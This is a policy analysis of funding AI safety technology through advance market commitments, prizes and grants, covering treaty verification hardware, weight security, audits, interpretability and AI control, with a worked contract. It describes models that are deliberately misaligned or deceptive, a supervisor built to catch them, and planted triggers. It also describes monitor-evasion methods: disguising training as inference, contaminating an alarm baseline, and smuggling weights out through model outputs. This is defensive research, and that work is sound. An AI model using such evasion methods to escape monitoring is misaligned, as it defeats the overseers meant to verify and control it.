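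Demand is missing because it depends on a treaty that may never come into force. Suppose a company could develop a device for $20 million and would earn $100 million from it if there were a treaty. If the company sees a 10% chance of a treaty, it expects to earn $10 million and does not invest. A top-up on each device sold would have to double the earnings under a treaty for the company to break even, and would still pay nothing without one. A guaranteed purchase would pay in either case, but might leave the sponsor with equipment it had little use for.

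A purchase promise also cannot create the treaty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a country a reason to stay in an agreement as technology and the balance of power change. The two sides would still have to trust inspectors, each other's declarations of how many chips they have, and whoever settles disputes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly leaves chip tracking outside its design, while acknowledging that a verification system fails if a country can build a data centre that inspectors do not know about.

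Fist and colleagues answer part of this objection by citing nuclear arms control, where countries often needed a way to verify an agreement before they would sign it. On this view, having devices ready makes a treaty more likely, so demand depends partly on supply. The argument is plausible, but it supports any funding that produces a working device, not AMCs in particular.

### Chip and model-weight security

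A thief who copied a model's weights, which are most of its parameters, could run the model without its owner's safeguards. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities built to protect models from advanced state attackers. These facilities divide the system into isolated parts and use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND says companies could build them today with proven technologies. If so, protecting models needs far less invention than verification between rival countries does.

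A sponsor can specify features such as a data diode or a casing that erases secrets when someone opens it. But its real aim is to stop theft by a skilled intelligence service, and no short test can show that a system would do so. Testers can prove that a system is insecure by breaking into it, but if they fail, another team might still find a way in. Basing the payment on forecasters' estimates of the risk would tie it more closely to the sponsor's aim, but a supplier could hardly calculate its expected revenue before the forecasters had made those estimates.

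A lack of demand explains part of the shortfall. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to protect models that are expensive to train, and they already buy security. They have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. Kraprayoon adds that securing AI infrastructure against states will probably take several years of research, and that companies may fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign of demand.

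Of the technologies considered here, secure inference facilities most resemble the pneumococcal vaccine, because the product is nearly ready and the question is who will pay for enough of it. But a government that wants secure facilities for its own military or emergency services can order them without an AMC. An AMC would make more sense for standard components that many data centres could use, particularly if a supplier needed large orders to justify a production line.

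### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it helps users make a biological weapon. Evaluation services already exist. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier.

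IFP describes the process as expensive and based largely on trust. The developer may have to hand over its most valuable property, and outsiders still cannot be sure that it left the model unchanged after the test. The verification hardware that IFP proposes could address both problems by proving that a particular model passed a test while revealing nothing else about it.

A sponsor can specify how many tests an auditor must run, but not how well it must look for problems. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be safe or the auditor may be careless. The sponsor could partly check this by secretly including models with known faults and counting how many of the faults the auditor finds, much as South Korea sent prepared samples to its COVID-19 laboratories. This would be a better measure of how well auditors find familiar faults than of how well they find new ones.

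The proposed top-up has a more serious flaw. A health ministry's co-payment helps to screen out useless vaccines, but an AI company that pays part of the cost of its own audit may prefer an auditor who finds little. If the company chooses the auditor, a subsidy would increase the number of audits but might send the money to the most lenient auditors.

A sponsor can avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and paying a fixed fee whatever the result. This is an ordinary service contract, which suits work that many organisations already know how to do. The main obstacle may then be access to the models, which the sponsor can buy only if the AI companies agree.

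### Interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour. A reliable method might reveal that a model was deceiving its users even when its answers looked normal. Researchers can already explain parts of some models, but no tool can certify that a model has no hidden aims.

Solutions to some narrow problems are easy to judge. Delaney cites a $50,000 competition in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked people to find a hidden trigger in a model. The organisers had planted the trigger, so they could recognise a correct answer at once. But finding one planted trigger does not show that a method would find a fault nobody planted.

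The proposed top-up would pay for the use of a tool rather than for solving a set problem. This works badly for software. Once a tool exists, another copy costs almost nothing, so there is no factory for the commitment to pay for. Use is also easy to fake. If a sponsor matched each dollar an AI company spent on a tool, the supplier could charge the company $1 million, collect another $1 million from the sponsor and quietly give the company a $1 million discount on something else. The company could also run the tool on every model and ignore the results.

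Grants therefore suit interpretability research, with small prizes for problems that have a known answer. If a tool proves useful, a sponsor could pay its developers to release it for free, which would reach more users than subsidizing each sale.

### Alignment methods and AI control

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers can improve how models behave, but there is no accepted test for whether a highly capable model is aligned. Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution in enough detail for a technical prize.

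One alternative is a very large prize, perhaps billions of dollars, awarded when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with great confidence that someone has solved the problem. Delaney thinks this would be a poor main strategy because progress will probably come in many small steps. Smaller annual prizes for the best research would reward those steps, but the judging would be subjective and would take experts' time.

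A reader of Delaney's essay proposed awarding prizes in hindsight. Ten juries would judge each of ten years, the first jury one year later, the second two years later, and so on up to ten. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most in the year being judged to make things go well. The hundred awards would cost $1 billion and finish in year 20. Because the scheme does not define success in advance, it could reward work that nobody foresaw, but no lender could estimate a researcher's chance of winning, so researchers could not use it to raise money.

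Alignment methods are also a poor fit on the remaining questions. Anyone can copy a published method, so nobody has to manufacture it, and AI companies already want models that follow their instructions. The field mostly lacks knowledge, and grants are better for producing it, as Kremer argued about basic research.

AI control, a field between hardware and alignment, aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. In Delaney's example, teams would use a weaker model to build a supervisor that flags malicious actions by a stronger model, which researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The prize rules would set a minimum reliability and a maximum amount of computing power.

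The rules would also have to limit false alarms, because a supervisor could catch every malicious action by flagging everything. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day, ten of them malicious. A supervisor that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, too many for a small team to examine. With both limits, a prize would suit control fairly well. A purchase promise would add little, because the result is again software.

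### Objections and replies

Delaney warns that suppliers will meet the letter of a specification rather than its purpose. If a verification device has to detect training runs longer than a day, for example, a supplier may build one that misses shorter runs, and a cheating developer will split its training into short runs. The problem is milder for vaccine sponsors, because regulators have long experience of testing vaccines and no AI regulator has comparable experience.

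Fist and colleagues propose a contest that would expose such gaps. Each team would receive a small computing cluster and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without detection, or for proving that another team had broken one. A sponsor could run the contest before setting the terms of a purchase, so that the final specification covers the tricks that worked.

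Giving judges more discretion also helps, but it makes the reward less certain. XPRIZE, an organisation that runs technology competitions, once withheld a grand prize from teams that had met its written criteria but had not satisfied its judges. A supplier would weigh that risk before spending millions of dollars. It is probably better for a purchase promise to let judges relax the specification but not tighten it, as the Center for Global Development's design did.

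Competitors for a prize also have reason to hide early results, so they may repeat one another's work and mistakes. Organisers can make openness a condition of payment. ARC Prize, which runs AI reasoning competitions, requires entrants to publish their code and methods, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* also sets aside $75,000 for teams that publish by deadlines during the contest, compared with a $700,000 grand prize.

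Requiring open designs is harder with a purchase promise, because a company that publishes its design may lose sales to a cheaper manufacturer that never paid for the research. But a verification device with a secret design would be nearly worthless, because neither side in a treaty would trust equipment it could not examine. IFP requires openness for this reason. A sponsor could pay for the published design with a grant or prize and then buy the devices from any manufacturer that made them well.

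A target may also become obsolete before anyone reaches it. Delaney gives the example of sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into simpler parts. Interpretability researchers favoured them and then largely moved away from them. A large prize for better sparse autoencoders would have kept people working on them. Specifying the result instead of the method reduces this risk, but the result can also lose its value. For example, a device designed for today's chips may not fit the next generation.

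Suppose a target has a 30% chance of becoming obsolete each year. It would have about a 34% chance of still mattering after three years, so a supplier that earned nothing from an obsolete product would need almost three times the reward to cover the same research. The sponsor could promise to pay anyway, but then it might buy useless equipment. Both problems are smaller for products that take a year than for chips that take three, which favours devices that technicians can add to existing data centres. IFP also wants its hardware to accept secure updates after installation, so that policy changes would not make it useless.

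The strongest alternative to public spending is regulation. If governments required AI companies to prove where their models run or how they protect their weights, the companies would have to buy the technology. Some investors expect such rules. Lucid Computing, a fifteen-person company whose product proves where a model ran, raised $13 million in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes the investment as a bet that regulators will force buyers to seek such proof. That is not far below Milton's upper estimate of all past spending on verification for international agreements.

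Regulation would move the cost from taxpayers to AI companies and their customers, which seems fair when the companies create the risk. It is probably the better way to increase demand for model-weight security and independent audits, since both already exist in some form. Regulators would find it harder to require a product that nobody can supply yet. They would have to wait for it, or set a deadline and hope that suppliers met it.

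A country cannot regulate its rivals. American rules could put verification devices in American data centres, but China would accept the devices in its own only under an agreement. A domestic rule could still help by giving manufacturers customers and experience before any treaty. A purchase promise could then be smaller, covering only the features that a treaty needs but domestic customers would not pay for.

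### Choosing between grants, prizes and purchases

Verification hardware is the most promising candidate for an AMC, but the choice between an AMC and grants depends heavily on timing. Milton counts fewer than a dozen projects worldwide, and a promise of several hundred million dollars could not quickly produce experienced engineers. It might draw in people from chip design and computer security, which is an advantage over grants to existing groups. But until more teams exist, much of the money could go to a few suppliers facing little competition. Sayed and Snyder also find that grants are usually cheaper when there are few firms.

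New teams also need equipment before they can compete. According to Fist and colleagues, a leading AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster tens of millions. A prize paid only at the end would exclude most universities and start-ups. Shared test clusters would let them take part without the sponsor having to pick a winner. Prizes alone may be enough for problems that need little hardware, such as identifying what kind of work a data centre is doing from its monitoring data.

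Delaney argues that paying later could make financial sense for donors whose wealth is in fast-growing AI companies, because they might more than double their money before a prize fell due. But a reader pointed out that this helps only if the donor earns more than the supplier could. If both can double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth the same to the supplier as £1 million today, and the donor saves nothing by waiting. A small hardware company often has to offer its investors very high returns, so paying it early may be cheaper even for a wealthy donor.

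The early work needs little money compared with the vaccine programmes. IFP's $30 million is 2% of the pneumococcal fund, and Milton thinks even a £10 million project would put Britain at the front of the field. If a few prototypes survived expert attacks, lack of demand would become a larger obstacle than unfinished research, and a purchase promise could then pay for factories and installation.

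A sponsor could now publish a draft specification for the devices it would buy, stating which claims a device should prove and how much it may slow ordinary work. It could then revise the draft as tests exposed weaknesses. This would cost little and give companies such as Amodo the guidance they have asked for. But investors would probably give the draft little weight until the sponsor added a binding promise to pay.

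## A sample contract for an AI verification device

A binding promise to buy verification hardware would have to settle details that a draft specification can leave open. The contract in this section is invented, and its figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

A sponsor offers to top up the price of the first 100,000 devices that let an outside party confirm what kind of work an AI cluster is doing. Any supplier whose device passes the test can sell it for $2,000. The data centre pays $500 of that and the sponsor pays $1,500, so the sponsor's fund is $150 million. Once those 100,000 devices are sold, the supplier must keep selling at a tail price of $900, which covers only the cost of production.

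### The arithmetic

The supplier has to spend $30 million on development, with a one-in-three chance of success. If the device works, the supplier spends another $20 million on tooling (the equipment for making the device in quantity) and $900 on each unit.

Each sale leaves the supplier $1,100 after production costs, so 100,000 sales leave $110 million, or $90 million after tooling. A one-in-three chance of $90 million is worth $30 million. This equals the development cost, so the supplier just meets the investment condition given earlier. The sponsor's expected cost is $50 million, because it owes nothing if the device fails.

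| Case | Price at which the supplier breaks even | Top-up | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | $2,000 | $1,500 | $150 million |
| Success is half as likely (one in six) | $2,900 | $2,400 | $240 million |
| Success is twice as likely (two in three) | $1,550 | $1,050 | $105 million |
| Data centres want only 20,000 devices | $6,400 | $5,900 | $118 million |
| One-in-six chance and only 20,000 devices | $10,900 | $10,400 | $208 million |

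If the sponsor kept the price at $2,000 and data centres bought only 20,000 devices, the supplier would earn $22 million on them, $2 million more than the tooling cost. It would have spent $30 million for a one-in-three chance of that $2 million. Enlarging the fund without raising the top-up would not help, because the supplier can collect only on devices it sells.

The table leaves out the return that investors expect while they wait. If they expect 30% a year, as they might from a small hardware company, and production and sales come three years after development, the original price rises from $2,000 to about $3,080.

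The development cost is also very uncertain. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) proposes the $30 million programme mentioned earlier for hardware built into AI chips, which would produce a mature prototype that industry would still have to turn into a product. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler gateway that would sit at the edge of a data centre and keep a tamper-evident record of everything entering or leaving. It estimates that a demonstration unit would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A sponsor could pay for several such prototypes with grants before setting the top-up. The table shows how much the sponsor would save if the prototypes improved the odds.

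### The specification

The sponsor must first decide whether to pay for each device or each chip covered. Some designs need a sensor on every chip, while others might cover a cluster of 100,000 chips with a few gateways, whose maker would earn very little from a top-up on each device. Paying for each chip covered would be fairer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Covering 100,000 of them, about 0.5%, would establish a production line but fall far short of what monitoring an agreement requires.

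Paying per chip would also allow methods that need no new device. A data centre could in principle prove mathematically which computation it had run. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A limit on the extra computing a method may require would exclude such proofs today but admit them if they became fast enough.

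Recent experiments suggest what accuracy a sponsor could require. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

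They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it hadn't learned from examples of them. The fourth mixed small updates to a model with ordinary inference, and the software caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a device that misses some cheating can still slow it down.

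Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The specification would therefore need a limit on false alarms, as in the AI control example.

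Such a device can also fail without anyone noticing. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using a recording of about 28 minutes of permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to that recording completely hid one kind of secret training. The monitor still flagged ordinary training, so it would have passed a simple check.

The independent teams that attack each device before approval should therefore also test how technicians install it and set it up. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* lists three ways to organise this: dedicated teams, closed competitions for vetted experts, and open competitions. A sponsor could use dedicated teams before approval and an open competition afterwards. Each design needs its own attacks. The gateway, for example, does not monitor power. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000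 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding data in its ordinary answers.

At the prices Fist and colleagues give, lending three teams a full rack each would cost more than $9 million, or about 6% of the fund. Early tests can be much cheaper, since Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp each needed only one chip. The sponsor should pay for testing separately, because a small supplier could not afford it.

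The specification must also state which adversaries the device has to withstand. Longview Philanthropy thinks a hostile state that does not mind being caught could probably defeat any device. Devices are more useful against an operator that would cheat only if it could avoid detection, so it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence. Longview suggests starting from FIPS 140-3, a US security standard for cryptographic equipment, but expects AI chips to need new research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends routine audits against similar standards written for AI hardware.

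The sponsor could hold back $300 of each top-up until the device had survived a year of attacks, to give the supplier a reason to fix faults after the sale. If the supplier thought it had a one-in-four chance of losing that money, the rest of the top-up would have to rise by $75 to make up for the expected loss.

### The judge

A government institute could judge the tests, since it has technical staff and no product to sell. Fist and colleagues suggest that either CAISI, a nonprofit partner or a panel of experts chosen by CAISI could judge prizes for verification. CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also has relevant industry contacts. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security lists speakers from Qualcomm, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business.

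But if the same government also funds the devices, it has the conflict of interest described earlier, and a rival may give its verdict little weight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that each side would have to trust that the other had not built a backdoor into the hardware. A neutral panel with members from both countries would be more credible, but either government could use its members to block a device for political reasons.

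The contract can reduce this problem by separating payment from acceptance. The supplier would qualify for payment if the judge decided that the device had passed the published tests. Each government would decide for itself whether to rely on the device under a treaty. Some designs would make that decision easier. In the gateway, for example, passive optical splitters let each side watch what the other's processors send, so neither has to trust a chip supplied by the other.

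Intelligence agencies may be the most capable testers, and Fist and colleagues want them involved. But an agency that finds a weakness has a reason to keep it secret and exploit it later. The contract could bar the judge from failing a device over an attack the supplier has not seen, but it could not force an agency to reveal what it knows. The sponsor should therefore also hire testers from several countries.

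### Demand from data centres

Data centres may refuse the device even at $500, though the price is unlikely to be their main objection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the price of an NVIDIA H100 chip at about $30,000, so $500 a chip would add less than 2%.

A more serious objection is that the device could expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models. They add that a probe owned by an outside inspector needs physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. The top-up would not pay for this access or monitoring, and few data centre operators would welcome it without a benefit in return.

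Some verification devices might gain a commercial market. Ammann and Dalrymple compare AI with the market for used cars before odometers, when honest sellers could not prove how far a car had travelled. An AI company might pay to prove to customers that it was running the model it had promised. But Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that companies will develop the technology on their own, because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives.

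The sponsor could protect the supplier by guaranteeing a quantity. If data centres bought only 20,000 devices, the sponsor could buy the other 80,000 at the full price, but this would bring its total cost to $190 million and leave it with devices that nobody wanted. It would do better to pay the supplier $1,100 not to make each unsold device. That would cost $88 million, or $118 million including the $30 million in top-ups. The original fund would cover this payment however few devices data centres bought. Paying slightly less, perhaps $1,000, would give the supplier a reason to keep looking for customers.

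A guarantee protects the supplier but does not get devices into data centres, so a government may have to require them, perhaps first in data centres it funds. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to need its own regulation. If the law required devices everywhere, data centres could pay the full $2,000, about 7% of the price of an H100, and the sponsor might not need to pay a top-up. The sponsor could still guarantee early orders while legislators debated the rule.

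A first customer could also help. Fist and colleagues propose building a pilot data centre with verification throughout, to show that the components work together at a reasonable cost. The pilot would probably need too few devices to justify a production line, but it would show other operators how much the devices slow ordinary work.

### Duration

The contract has to last long enough for the supplier to develop the device and sell 100,000 units, which could easily take five years. By then data centres may have replaced most of their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a new chip design takes over a year to become a large part of the world's stock. Gargiulo and Kulp have not shown that their method works on any chip other than the H200.

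Changes in AI could matter even more. A device that distinguishes training from inference would be much less useful if models kept learning while they answered users.

The contract could require the device to work on the chips in common use on the delivery date. Cost is another reason to favour devices that technicians can add to existing hardware. Adding a $2,000 device to each of 4 million chips would cost $8 billion, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing that many H100s would cost $120 billion.

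The sponsor also needs to be able to cancel the contract if the device becomes obsolete. In that case, it can make the same payment for unsold devices. If it cancelled after 40,000 sales, it would pay $1,100 for each of the other 60,000, or $66 million. The supplier would still break even, and the sponsor would pay $24 million less than it would otherwise have owed in top-ups. As in the draft malaria contract, an independent panel should decide whether to cancel.

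### The trigger

The sponsor could buy the devices as soon as they pass the test or wait until states sign an agreement that requires them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an agreement during the contract. If the sponsor waits, the supplier has one chance in thirty of earning anything, because the device must work and the agreement must be signed. The supplier's break-even price rises to $10,100, and the fund rises to $960 million.

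Combining fixed payments with a top-up on each device avoids such a large pledge. The sponsor could pay $90 million when the device passes and $20 million for the tooling. If an agreement followed, the sponsor would top up each device by only $400, because the supplier would already have recovered its other costs.

| When the sponsor pays | Most it could owe | Expected cost | When devices would be available |
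|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the device passes | $150 million | $50 million | Before any agreement |
| Only after an agreement | $960 million | $32 million | After the supplier has built a production line |
| Partly at each stage | $150 million | $38 million | Soon after an agreement |

Waiting has the lowest expected cost because the sponsor never pays to make devices for a treaty that does not happen. But few suppliers would accept those odds, or trust a sponsor to pay $10,100 for a device that costs $900 to make. The mixed contract costs an extra $6 million on average to have the production line ready, plus a yearly fee for upkeep. It is closer to a prize with a capacity reservation than to an AMC, but it suits a product whose main use depends on a treaty.

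The trigger should be an event that shows states need the devices. A signature may come too early, because the devices can monitor only data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public sources had located facilities containing only 15% of the world's frontier chips. A better trigger might be the date when the parties exchange lists of their data centres. Suppliers would also want a smaller payment at signature so they could begin buying parts.

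### Who could pay

The $150 million fund would be large for this field. Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million in a round of grants for verification hardware that closed in June 2025.

Governments can afford the sum, and Britain has already set aside more than that for AI chips. But the sum would be almost twice the $84 million a year that Fist and colleagues recommend as a minimum budget for the US agency CAISI. They also note that a 2010 law lets US federal agencies run prize competitions with money from private nonprofits. A donor might therefore provide the $90 million payment for passing the test, while CAISI acted as judge.

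The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is one possible donor. Zaremba says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience and expects to spend $25 billion over the coming years on resilience and life sciences together. Its priorities include "public infrastructure to verify models' safe deployment", but Zaremba does not propose buying devices. The foundation held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has the wealth to make such a commitment, but it would have to give away money much faster than in 2025.

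Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 created another group of potential donors. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which the company will match. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

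Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The Public Benefit Fund has not announced when it will start making grants. A purchase commitment might suit these donors because most of the money is due only after a device works.

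However, a supplier could not borrow against a pledge that the donor can revoke or whose value depends on a share price. The donor would need to sell enough shares to put $150 million in escrow. At the price on 23 November, that would have taken about 1.7 million shares, or 0.2% of the Public Benefit Fund.

These donors also have a conflict of interest, because their wealth comes from companies whose computing the devices would monitor. They might prefer a lenient specification, or one that suited their own company's data centres better than a rival's. They could still provide the money if an independent trustee held it and they had no part in writing the specification or choosing the judge.
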